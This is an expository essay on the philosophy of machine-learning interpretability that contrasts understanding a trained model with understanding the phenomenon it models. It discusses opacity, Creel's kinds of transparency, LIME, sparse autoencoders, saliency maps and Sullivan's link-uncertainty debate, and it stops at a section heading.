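# Understanding a trained model and understanding the phenomenon it models

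## What is the difference between understanding a model and understanding what it models?

Machine-learning models are computer programs that predict outcomes after being adjusted to fit past data. Scientists use them to predict the folded shapes of proteins and to replace slow parts of climate simulations. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) surveys these and many other applications. A scientist who has an accurate model may want to understand how the model gets from the data it receives to the prediction it returns. The scientist may also want to understand the part of the world that the predictions are about, such as why proteins fold as they do, or why some people develop a disease and others don't. Philosophers of science and machine-learning researchers disagree about how much the first kind of understanding contributes to the second.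 The disagreement matters in practice because scientists often study how an accurate model works in the hope of learning about the world.

### Trained models

A machine-learning model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a patient's chance of being diagnosed with diabetes within a year. Each past patient supplies an input *x*, a list of numbers from the medical record, and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the patient was diagnosed in that time and 0 if not. A very simple model multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A neural network repeats that operation many times, in units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed function to it and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the parameters.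 Buijsman and Durán write that a typical model has millions of them and the largest have trillions.

The modeller chooses the number of layers, the curve and the data, but training sets the weights. The weights usually start at random values. The training procedure compares the model's outputs with the recorded outcomes, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the total error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds the training stops, leaving a fixed function from inputs to predictions. Here, "trained model" always means this function, not the procedure that produced it.

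A good fit to the training data proves little, since a model with enough parameters can memorise its examples. Modellers therefore hold some data back and score the trained model on it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan notes in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that this practice still relies on the statistical assumption that a model that fits a large enough set of examples will also fit unobserved cases. The assumption is safest when the new cases resemble the old ones, so a good test score at one hospital is weaker evidence about a hospital with very different patients.

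Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use the letters *f*, *h* and *g* for the phenomenon, the model and the explanation. The phenomenon, *f*, is the process in the world that determines which outcome goes with which input. The trained model, *h*, approximates *f*. (The letter fits because machine-learning researchers often call a model a "hypothesis" about a "target function".) The explanation, *g*, is about the model rather than directly about the phenomenon. For instance, *g* could be a table that gives each entry in a patient's record a share of the credit for the patient's risk score.

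Each link has its own standard of success. Reliability is how closely the predictions of *h* match the outcomes of *f*, and faithfulness is how accurately *g* describes what *h* does. Neither standard compares *g* with *f*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from persuasiveness, because an explanation can be fluent and convincing but miss the computations that produced the output.

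Treated purely as a mathematical function, *f* only pairs inputs with outcomes. But a phenomenon also has what Oh and Jin call structure, by which they mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation: what brings about what, by which steps, and what would have happened had things gone differently. People who want to understand a disease want to know its structure, not only who falls ill.

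### Two questions about a checkerboard

The difference between understanding *h* and understanding *f* is easiest to see in a model with no hidden parts. The economist Thomas Schelling built one to study why people of different races live apart, first in a 1969 memorandum for the RAND Corporation and then at length in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He wrote the model's rule himself instead of training it on data, and ran it by hand.

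In the version that Sullivan discusses, actors of two types occupy some squares of a grid and leave the others empty. An actor moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and the process repeats until nobody moves. An actor with eight neighbours therefore stays when five of them are of the other type (62.5%) and leaves when six are (75%). The grid ends up segregated even though actors will stay where most of their neighbours are of the other type.

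Schelling's own runs used a stricter rule, under which a counter was content only if at least half of its neighbours were of its own type. In one run he scattered 138 counters at random over a board of 208 squares. At the start, the average share of neighbours of the same type was 53% for one type and 46% for the other, and 43 counters were discontented. He moved these to the nearest squares that met the rule, then moved any counters that had become discontented in the meantime, until all were content. By then the averages had risen to about five-sixths for one type and four-fifths for the other, far above the half that the rule required.

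An explanation of how this simulation works cites the rule, the starting position and how one departure changes the mixture for the remaining neighbours, some of whom then leave too. A person could give that explanation without knowing that the counters stand for households and the empty squares for vacant homes. The explanation can also be incomplete even though the whole rule fits into two sentences, because understanding of a model comes in degrees. Hayes (2013) observed that, after decades of computer experiments, mathematicians could prove little about the model, including how the amount of segregation depends on the actors' intolerance.

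Studying the board cannot settle the further question of why real cities are segregated. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the economic sorting that separates rich from poor, and he did not claim that individual choice mattered more than either. He also warned that an overall pattern of segregation doesn't usually reveal people's motives, so a board's resemblance to a city is poor evidence that the city became segregated in the same way. According to *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, most social scientists considered housing discrimination the main cause until the 1980s, and preferences gained a larger place only when researchers re-examined the question in the 1980s and 1990s. A short notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), praises the model but denies that it has anything to do with how American racial segregation arose.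 The entry gives no argument for this denial, and surveys of residents' preferences count against it. Both sides agree on how the counters move, so only evidence about American cities could resolve their disagreement.

### The same questions about a medical network

*Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a system, built by a team at Mount Sinai in New York, that predicts disease from hospital records. A neural network first learned to fill in blanks that the researchers had made in the records of 704,587 patients, and in doing so it learned to compress each record from 41,072 possible entries to 500 numbers. A second stage, trained on 200,000 other patients, turned those numbers into a risk score for each of 78 diseases by combining the votes of 100 decision trees per disease. The trained model *h* is this whole chain, from record to risk scores.

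The team tested it on another 76,214 patients, using their records up to the end of 2013 to predict new diagnoses in 2014. Their main measure was the chance that a patient who goes on to get a disease receives a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. Deep Patient averaged 0.773 across the diseases, compared with 0.659 for the same decision trees using the uncompressed records. For schizophrenia, it reached 0.853.

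Explaining how Deep Patient arrives at a high score for schizophrenia is different from explaining why people develop schizophrenia. Deep Patient's builders could describe its training and the layout of its network, but they conceded that the features it had learned were hard to interpret. Sullivan quotes one of them, Joel Dudley, as saying "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The question of why people develop schizophrenia would make sense even if Deep Patient had never existed, and an answer would mention brains, genes and lives rather than layers and votes.

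Ordinary speech blurs the two. "Why is this patient at high risk?" can mean what in the record raised the score, or what is making the patient ill. The inputs to Deep Patient show how different the answers can be. Miotto and colleagues counted how often each laboratory test appeared in a record but left out the results. Suppose a faithful explanation *g* showed that scores for some disease depend heavily on the number of blood tests. That would be true of *h*, but it would not follow that blood tests cause the disease, since a doctor who already suspects it will order more of them. The researchers found that test counts were of little use for high blood pressure and uncomplicated diabetes, because routine check-ups screen nearly everyone for these.

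Buijsman and Durán report a distinction between process explanations, which account for how a model came to a particular prediction, and phenomenon explanations, which account for the thing predicted.

### Kinds of understanding

"Understanding the phenomenon" is ambiguous, and arguments about machine learning often depend on which sense is meant. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something happens, and it requires grasping a correct or nearly correct explanation. A doctor understands sickle cell anaemia in this sense if she knows that a mutation alters the patient's haemoglobin, that the altered haemoglobin deforms red blood cells, and that the deformed cells block small vessels and cause pain.

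Objectual understanding is understanding of a subject matter. It requires some knowledge of the subject and a grasp of how its parts are connected, but Oh and Jin point out that these connections may be merely logical or probabilistic. For example, an experienced nurse may know which complaints tend to occur together and which usually come first, without knowing why. The nurse still understands something about these illnesses, and a predictive model could plausibly teach this kind of understanding.

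A how-possibly explanation describes what could produce a phenomenon, while a how-actually explanation describes what does produce it. Schelling's checkerboard is the standard example of a how-possibly explanation. It shows that mild preferences could segregate a city without any discrimination by institutions, so Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2011), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, treat it as one entry in a menu of possible explanations. A how-actually explanation of segregation in a particular city would need evidence from that city, such as records showing that landlords turned black families away, or surveys and moving histories showing that households left when the mixture on their street changed. Sullivan notes that only limited evidence of this kind for Schelling's mechanism has arrived, many years after the model did. The model's rule stayed the same, but the evidence strengthened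 the case that people in cities behave somewhat as the counters do.

Philosophers disagree about how much understanding a how-possibly explanation provides. Sullivan counts grasping a possible mechanism as a form of understanding. On stricter views, which Oh and Jin adopt for claims about a phenomenon's structure, explanatory understanding requires a how-actually explanation, and a possible mechanism yields objectual understanding at most. Deep Patient poses a problem for Sullivan's view. Sullivan says that Deep Patient explains how a single model can predict many diseases. It does, but that is a fact about prediction, and someone could know it without knowing of any possible cause of schizophrenia. Schelling's model, by contrast, proposes a mechanism for the phenomenon it models.

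### An unsettled vocabulary

The same words mean different things in different literatures. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, complain that physicists often use "interpretability", "explainability", "transparency" and several other terms interchangeably. They propose distinguishing interpretability, which concerns a model's structure, from explainability, which concerns its scientific content. A model is interpretable if one can understand, or at least approximate, how it gets from inputs to outputs. It is explainable if one can map what one has found in the model onto existing knowledge of the physical system.

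Gambhir and colleagues illustrate interpretability with Newton's law of gravitation. With the wrong constant, the law would misdescribe every orbit but would be just as interpretable, so interpretability in this sense doesn't depend on whether the model is true. Explainability requires connecting what is found in the model to physics. A physicist may be able to inspect the patterns that an image-processing network has learned to detect but be unable to connect them with any physical quantity. Such a network is interpretable, to a degree, without being explainable. Gambhir and colleagues think models are not generally explainable without being interpretable, because one has to find something in a model before relating it to physics.

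Even their "explainability" falls short of explaining the phenomenon. It relates a model to what physicists already know, and the relation could be perfectly clear while the phenomenon stayed mysterious. Elsewhere the word points in other directions. In the field called explainable AI, to "explain" usually means to produce a *g*, a description of the model. Philosophers of science who ask whether a model explains usually mean whether it explains *f*. (The letters are no more stable than the words: in the physics review *f* stands for the model.)

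From here on, "interpretability" means the study of a model's own computation, not of the phenomenon. We always specify whether an "explanation" is of the model or of the phenomenon. Understanding of the model means grasping how *h* computes its outputs, and understanding with the model means grasping *f* by using *h*.

One can ask whether understanding a model is necessary or sufficient for using it to understand a phenomenon. If it is necessary, Dudley's admission counts against using Deep Patient to learn about disease. Sullivan thinks the larger obstacle is a lack of evidence connecting model and world. The checkerboard suggests that understanding the model is not sufficient, since anyone can learn its rule quickly and still not know why Chicago is segregated. But nobody fitted the checkerboard to Chicago, and one might expect more from a model that predicts real outcomes well. Both questions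 also depend on what counts as knowing how a model works, because a person may know the algorithm but not the code, or the code but not what happened on a particular run.

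## What are the different ways of knowing how a model works?

Discussions of how well people know their models usually start from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know, at that time, every element of the process relevant to what they want to know. It is essentially opaque if a being of that kind could never know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on the person, so a program may be opaque to a doctor but not to its programmer. Alvarado, in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), objects that some of the opacity of simulations and machine learning doesn't come from their users' limitations.

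Humphreys thought a process would be transparent if people could divide it into steps, each acceptable on its own and in combination with the rest. Where this was impossible, he advised scientists to stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks he gave up too early, because a system can be transparent in more than one way. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

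Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and examines the opacity that remains for skilled people who can see the whole program. Gambhir and colleagues take a broader view and count access, published code and documentation as parts of interpretability, since nobody can interpret a model that its owner keeps closed.

### Makeshift fixes in climate models

Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg were as pessimistic as Humphreys in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010). A global climate model combines many smaller models, of the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice, clouds, vegetation and so on. Adding one can disrupt the others, and programmers often repair the damage with a "kludge", a local fix that makes the program work but has no basis in climate theory. Lenhard and Winsberg think that understanding a climate model means being able to say how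 much each smaller model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole, and that this is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds two causes, parameterisation and tuning. In parameterisation, modellers replace a process that is too small or complicated to calculate, such as the growth of cloud droplets, with a simpler formula. In tuning, they adjust numbers until the output looks right. Lenhard thinks that these techniques erode the boundaries between a model's parts, and that complex simulations can't entirely avoid using them.

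Creel counts kludges, or makeshift fixes, as a failure of functional transparency. These fixes can change a climate model's algorithm, so the equations in its documentation may describe a tidier algorithm than the one the computer carries out.

How much this hinders climate scientists is a separate question. O'Loughlin (2023) points to their success in diagnosing errors and suggests that they may have a working knowledge of how the models behave that they can't fully put into words. *Fixing High-ECS Models* examines a harder case, in which some advanced models gave inappropriate values for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and it was not obvious that scientists could find the cause and repair the models piece by piece. Even successful repairs wouldn't refute Lenhard and Winsberg, since a scientist could trace one error to one component without being able to tell how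 much each component contributes to what the model gets right. Such repairs would support Creel's view that partial transparency is worth having when full transparency is out of reach.

### Errors in code, hardware and data

Creel's main example of structural opacity comes from cosmology. CLASS, written in C, and CAMB, written in Fortran, are two standard packages for cosmological calculations. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, implemented the same mathematical model in both packages and compared the results. The comparison uncovered coding errors, and the scientists had to check details such as the accuracy of numerical integration before the two packages agreed closely enough. Errors like these produce plausible numbers and no warning, and cosmologists had relied on the packages without knowing the errors were there.

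The case doesn't separate the first two kinds of transparency as neatly as Creel suggests. The cosmologists knew which algorithm they wanted the packages to carry out, but code with errors carries out a slightly different one, and nobody knew which. So the cosmologists lacked functional transparency as well, unless "the algorithm" means the intended one.

Run transparency concerns problems that reading the code would not reveal. For example, balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere to measure faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that height, cosmic rays can flip a stored 0 to a 1 and corrupt the data. The builders therefore use circuits that resist such flips and can detect and repair the ones that occur.

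Creel's other example of run opacity is about data. Some American courts use computer-generated scores to predict whether a defendant will offend again, and the scores often rely on the number of earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one race for the same crime, that bias will skew the scores. Creel argues that neither the algorithm nor the code would show this, and that one has to know how the data was collected.

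That stretches the concept of run transparency considerably, from facts about a computer, such as a flipped bit, to facts about the world, such as the habits of the police. A person could know every number that went into a run, and everything the hardware did with it, without knowing why some people had more arrests on their records.

### Whether one kind of transparency brings the others

Creel holds that people can have any one of the three kinds of knowledge without the others. Part of her case is easy to accept. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages and structure the code in many ways, so knowing the algorithm reveals little about the code. Knowing both wouldn't reveal that a cosmic ray had flipped a bit in last night's data, and an engineer could find the flipped bit without knowing what the program was for.

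Going from structure to algorithm is more contentious, because Humphreys expected that dividing a computation into steps would make the whole understandable. Creel replies that such a division is easy to get, since most programs are already divided into functions and a programmer can trace any execution afterwards. Humphreys attributed opacity partly to computers' speed, but slowing a long program down wouldn't help if reading all of its steps took more than a lifetime. Even a reader who finished might not see how the steps together produced the result.

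Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, proposed that a model is transparent if a person could work through the calculation for a prediction in reasonable time. Creel objects that one easy path through a program does not make the whole program transparent, because that path might lead straight to an error message.

Creel's argument works if structural transparency means knowing the parts of a program and their connections. But she also defines it as knowing how the code realises a particular algorithm, which requires knowing what the algorithm is. On this stronger definition, structural transparency includes functional transparency. *Contextual Trust* (2023) makes the milder point that source code sometimes gives a reader a good enough description of the algorithm, though it is hard to infer the code from the algorithm, and neither tells the reader about the hardware or the input data.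 Creel can accept this, because she says that an increase in one kind of transparency sometimes increases another and denies only that it must.

One of Creel's examples confuses understanding a model with understanding the phenomenon it models. In 1978, the economist Ray Fair published a model of American elections in which the party in power wins re-election if the economy is strong. Creel says that the model remains opaque until someone explains the processes behind the correlation. Yet anyone can see how the model gets from the state of the economy to its prediction. The voters' behavior still needs explaining, so in this report's terms, Fair's model is transparent but the phenomenon is poorly understood.

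### A network small enough to read

A toy example shows what each kind of transparency would consist in for a neural network. Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and is on when exactly one of them is up. A network receives the two positions, *x*₁ and *x*₂, as 1 for up and 0 for down. It should return 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. A network with two hidden units, *a* and *b*, can do this:

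*a* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*b* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *a* − 2*b*

With one switch up, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the output *y* is 1. With both up, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so *y* is 0. With both down, *a*, *b* and *y* are all 0.

A person has functional transparency about this trained model if they know its rule, which is to return 1 when exactly one input is 1. Structural transparency means knowing how the parts produce that result: *a* counts the raised switches, *b* is above zero only when both are up, and the output subtracts *b* twice to cancel the count. Run transparency might mean knowing which positions somebody entered on Tuesday evening, whether the sensors on the switches worked, and whether the computer stored the numbers correctly.

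A second network could follow the same rule with different parts, using max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) as its hidden units and adding them together. *Contextual Trust* reads Creel's "functional" in the mathematical sense of a function. On that reading, someone who knows the rule has functional transparency about both networks, even though they arguably use different algorithms to compute the same function.

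Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it, and she applies "functional transparency" to both. Lipton had reserved "algorithmic transparency" for knowledge of the learning algorithm. This algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Programmers usually know it well because they wrote or chose it, but they usually don't know the learned algorithm.

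Training would rarely produce weights as neat as the ones above. Multiplying everything inside the brackets of *a* by 1.7 and dividing the weight on *a* in the last line by 1.7 leaves every prediction the same. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore implement the staircase rule, and most of them look meaningless. With two hidden units, a patient reader could still work out the rule. With thousands, Creel points out, a reader could calculate every unit's response to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each unit contributed. Gambhir and colleagues compare this with a pseudo-random number generator, whose output a person could work out from the code in principle but not in practice.

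### Studying a model from the outside

Researchers have developed methods that describe a trained network without tracing its calculations. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is one that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It is a post-hoc method, and it needs only the ability to run the model. Suppose a model has diagnosed a patient with flu. The researcher makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with some entries removed, and runs the model on all of them. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum, *g*, to the results. It chooses the coefficients of *g* to make this total as small as possible:

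Σ π(*z*) [*h*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

Here *z* is an altered copy of the patient's record, *h*(*z*) is the model's prediction for that copy, and *g*(*z*) is the weighted sum's prediction. The factor π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original record, so differences between the two predictions count most for those copies. LIME also limits how many entries *g* may use, so the doctor receives a short list, such as sneezing, headache and absence of fatigue, instead of thousands of small influences.

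Suppose only the first switch in the staircase example is up, so the network returns 1. Changing either switch alone gives 0. If we give no weight to the most distant copy, in which both switches have changed, the weighted sum that fits is *g* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. On this explanation, raising the first switch turns the lamp on and raising the second turns it off, which is correct for small changes from this starting point. If only the second switch is up, the same method gives *g* = *x*₂ − *x*₁. Each explanation is faithful near its own case, but neither gives the rule for all four cases. LIME would also give the same explanations for both staircase networks, even though their hidden units differ, because it uses only their outputs.

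Creel concedes that LIME's linear model is not how the original system decides, and calls the result an "ersatz explanation". She still classes it as a form of functional transparency because it gives a high-level account of one decision. This seems to conflict with her definition, which requires knowing the algorithm that the system carries out, and with her objection to Lipton that one transparent path can't stand in for the whole model. LIME gives local knowledge of what a model does, which can be very useful. To take Creel's example, if it revealed that a model predicts short-sightedness from toe injuries, someone would know to look for a mistake.

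Feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, which is the reverse of training. The researcher starts with random noise and picks an output, such as the network's score for "dumbbell". A program calculates for each pixel whether brightening it slightly would raise the score, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. (Creel describes a variant that tries random modifications and keeps the better one.) Researchers usually add constraints to discourage meaningless speckle. The result is a picture that the network scores highly as a dumbbell. Researchers can use the same method to make pictures for a single unit inside the network.

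When researchers at Google did this in 2015, the dumbbells in their images had pieces of arm attached. They suspected that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. Creel classes visualisation as run transparency because it revealed this feature of the training data.

Creel's label is again debatable. The calculation uses the finished weights and no photographs, so it directly shows which images the learned function scores highly. That is partial functional knowledge, and Creel says that visualisation supports an understanding of which features the algorithm uses. The claim about the photographs was a further guess, which the researchers introduced with "maybe" and someone could test by looking through them. Her classification makes better sense if the "run" is the training run, whose input data were those photographs. The picture then gives direct evidence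 about the learned algorithm and indirect evidence about one run of the learning algorithm.

### Taking a network apart

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the steps between a trained network's input and output, which neither LIME nor a picture of a dumbbell does. Researchers look for the network's internal variables and the algorithms that connect them. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) compares this work with how biologists explain an organ by identifying its parts, finding out what each part does, and showing how the parts together produce the organ's behaviour. Researchers often test their account of a network by switching off a component or forcing it to be active, then checking whether the output changes as the account predicts.

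One of Rabiza's examples is a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of how InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, detects curves. Working backwards from units that respond to curves, they grouped the units in the first five convolutional layers into families and traced the weights between them. Early units respond to simple striped patterns at particular angles. Later ones combine these responses into lines, then into slight curves, and finally into full curves. Nobody had designed this arrangement, which emerged in training.

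The researchers then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow their account. On the same artificial images, the hand-built curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones. This is stronger evidence than a persuasive diagram, because a network built from a seriously mistaken account would probably have behaved differently. But it covers only a small part of what the trained network does.

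Language models present an additional problem: a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the units make poor parts for an explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find better ones. Suppose a layer has 512 units. Its activations on a piece of text form a list of 512 numbers, **a**. The autoencoder converts this list into a much longer list of features, **f**, and then tries to rebuild the original from the features:

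**f** = max(0, *W***a** + **b**)

**â** = *V***f** + **c**

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and *V* and the lists **b** and **c** to make the following quantity small:

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so for any text most entries of **f** end up at zero. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the strength of this second penalty, and hopes that each of the few active features will correspond to something recognisable in the text.

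In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a small language model. According to Rabiza, they trained autoencoders on activations from 8 billion data points and decomposed a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. Some features responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the original units. In another test, one language model wrote a description of each feature or unit, and a second used the description to predict when it would be active. The predictions were more accurate for the features. Activating a feature artificially also changed the model's output in predictable ways.

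These results are good evidence that many features correspond to something in the model's computation, but the list of features depends partly on how many the researchers allow the autoencoder to use. Rabiza describes this choice as a "knob" that gives a coarser or finer view of the same layer. The reconstruction also usually omits some of the layer's activity. The autoencoder is itself a trained model, so anyone who relies on it needs reasons to think that it is faithful to the original model. Some features may be so abstract that people have no word for them.

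Rabiza presents both studies as proofs of principle, which fairly describes the state of the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists unsolved problems in the field's methods, foundations and applications. Gambhir and colleagues (2026) still rank deep networks as "barely interpretable". They also question the common practice of inspecting the attention weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These weights show how strongly the processing of each word draws on the others, but it remains unclear how faithfully they reflect the underlying computation.

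Creel doubted that a map of parts could help with deep networks, because the parts are so small, simple and numerous. Rabiza replies that researchers can choose larger parts, such as curve circuits or features, and concludes that this approach increases structural transparency but may fall short of the other two kinds in Creel's scheme. That conclusion fits sparse autoencoders, which identify parts but not the algorithm those parts carry out. But it understates what the curve study achieved, because someone who can rebuild a component from an account of how it works knows its algorithm, at least approximately, and so has functional transparency about it. The subtitle of *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), "Mechanistic Interpretability for Algorithmic Understanding of Neural Networks", shows that the field also aims at this kind of understanding.

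### How a network works and what it has learned

All the methods so far concern the computation. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif observes that people who call an AI system opaque sometimes mean its algorithm and sometimes mean the model, that is, the algorithm taken as a representation of something in the world. Greif connects this ambiguity with the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between how-opacity and what-opacity. Greif summarizes how-opacity as ignorance of how a model operates and what-opacity as ignorance of what it represents. Boge's own definitions are closer to the process of learning. How-opacity concerns how training changes the network in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what about the data makes the predictions succeed.

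Boge considers the two independent because researchers can reduce either one without reducing the other. For example, a computer scientist could study how information passes through the layers of a network that picks out a certain type of particle collision as it trains, without considering what the data describe. A physicist could instead remove all differences in one quantity, such as a particle's mass, from the data and train the network again. If its accuracy fell sharply, the physicist would learn that the original network had depended on that quantity, without examining any of its weights.

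Greif suggests that what-opacity comes more fundamentally from the universality of computers than from the size of modern networks. Complexity makes a computation hard to follow, which simplification can sometimes fix. Universality means that the same few elementary operations can model any process that can be described in computable steps. Greif compares the elements of a traditional model to brush strokes in a picture, each of which may depict something, and the elements of a computer model to letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing on their own. Some models are exceptions, such as models of the brain whose architecture is meant to resemble the brain's. In most neural networks, though, nobody chose the individual weights to stand for anything, and a person could understand every weight without knowing what the whole network represents.

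The staircase network illustrates Greif's point even though it is simple. Its formulas would predict equally well whether two tossed coins show different faces, so a reader could know the rule and the role of each hidden unit without knowing that the numbers refer to switches and a lamp. Of Creel's three kinds of transparency, only run transparency could supply this information, and only because she includes in it knowledge of where the data came from.

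## Does understanding the phenomenon require understanding the model?

Sullivan thinks that scientists can use a neural network to understand a phenomenon without understanding the network any better than they do now. In her view, the obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that scientists can understand a phenomenon this way only in a fairly undemanding sense of "understand".

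### Details that make no difference

Sullivan starts from ordinary programs. The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 7 is 5,040. One program calculates it by keeping a running product: 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040. Another treats the factorial of 7 as 7 times the factorial of 6, treats that as 6 times the factorial of 5, and so on, and multiplies only after it reaches 1. Both programs return the same numbers, so if a climate model needs factorials, a scientist can explain a climate pattern without knowing which program supplies them. Sullivan calls this kind of ignorance an implementation black box. She allows that it sometimes matters. For instance, someone who wants to inspect the calculation halfway through has a reason to choose the running product.

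Sullivan's second example is Schelling's model of segregation. The model offers the same possible explanation of segregation whether a person runs it with coins on a chessboard or in any programming language. Nobody needs to follow the path of a particular coin to understand this explanation. She thinks this would hold even if the program picked the next coin at random, making the final arrangement unpredictable, because the explanation depends only on the general result that mild preferences produce a segregated board.

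Even on Sullivan's view, some understanding of the model is necessary. She agrees that if all anyone knew about Schelling's model was that scattered dots go in and clustered dots come out, it could hardly explain segregation, or anything else. She thinks neural networks are better understood than this, since their builders know how training works, test the result on new cases, and have indirect ways of finding out which inputs matter to a prediction. The dispute is therefore about how much understanding of the model is necessary.

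To show that link uncertainty is what limits understanding, Sullivan compares three networks she considers equally opaque. One is trained to detect melanoma in photographs of moles. Dermatologists have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to the chance that it is cancerous, so she thinks the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from hospital records, provides less understanding because medicine knows less about why the patterns in those records precede disease.

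The third network, which Wang and Kosinski described in 2018, guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, it picked out the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took the result as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormones in the womb. But they noted that the network tracked grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with the effect of those hormones on the face. Sullivan concludes that the network provides no understanding of why people's orientations differ.

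Räz and Beisbart accept that links matter, but point out that the comparison can't show that opacity doesn't matter. A gardener who gives three plants the same light and different amounts of water may learn that plants need water, but not that they can do without light. The melanoma case has a further weakness, because most of the understanding in it seems to come from dermatology. Sullivan anticipates a worry of this kind and replies that even if models are temporary tools that scientists discard once they have better evidence, nobody has shown that scientists must understand the tools better.

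### Is a neural network like a factorial program?

Räz and Beisbart think the comparison with factorials fails because everyone knows what a factorial program is supposed to compute. Their counterexample is a network that learns to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. If every pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, far more than any computer could check.

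Let *f* be the function that maps each image to the digit people would read in it, and let *h* be the trained network. Nobody can write *f* as a short rule, as one can the factorial function, and people know its values only for the images they have looked at. The weights specify *h* completely, but *h* is so complicated that researchers sometimes can't predict how a slight change to an image will affect the output. In Creel's terms, they lack functional transparency.

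In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a later reply to two other critics, Sullivan holds that people must know an algorithm's goal but can often remain ignorant of how it achieves that goal. People do know that the network's goal is to read digits, but knowing the goal tells them much less here than it does with factorials. A programmer can prove that a factorial program is correct, and then anyone who knows what a factorial is knows what the program will return. Nobody has such a proof for a digit reader, only a high score on a test. Knowing the goal helps even less with Deep Patient, because "predict schizophrenia" doesn't indicate which patients should get high scores.

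The comparison with Schelling's model has a similar flaw. Schelling chose his rules, and they restate a simple story in which people leave neighbourhoods where they are heavily outnumbered. A scientist can reason from that story to what the model will do. Training sets a network's weights without providing such a story. A scientist who doesn't know what a network has learned is therefore missing its rule, not just a detail like the path of one coin in Schelling's model.

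Sullivan relies partly on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's classification. She thinks tests of this kind reveal enough about how a network works to "open the door" to understanding the phenomenon. A basic saliency map lists the derivative ∂*h*/∂*x*ᵢ of the network's score *h* with respect to each pixel *x*ᵢ, at one image.

Räz and Beisbart object that this information is only local, as LIME's is. Such information can mislead badly, as an artificial example shows. Suppose the score is the product of the brightness of two pixels, *h* = *x*₁*x*₂. The derivative for the first pixel is then *x*₂, and the derivative for the second is *x*₁. If both pixels are black, with brightness 0, both derivatives are 0, so the map marks neither pixel as relevant, even though the score depends only on these two pixels.

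Some saliency maps may not describe the network even locally. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of trained networks, and separately trained networks on data with scrambled labels, to see whether the maps changed. A map that stays much the same can't reflect what the original network learned. Some widely used methods failed these tests. Researchers have since found that probing, sparse autoencoders and other methods can also produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights.

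The maps can still reveal faults, such as a network distinguishing wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, which is one of Sullivan's examples. Räz and Beisbart agree that finding such faults is valuable, but they argue that a network can have faults even when its map shows none.

### Predicting, suggesting and explaining

Much of the disagreement depends on what it takes to understand a phenomenon with a model. Räz and Beisbart find three achievements in Sullivan's examples that might count as such understanding.

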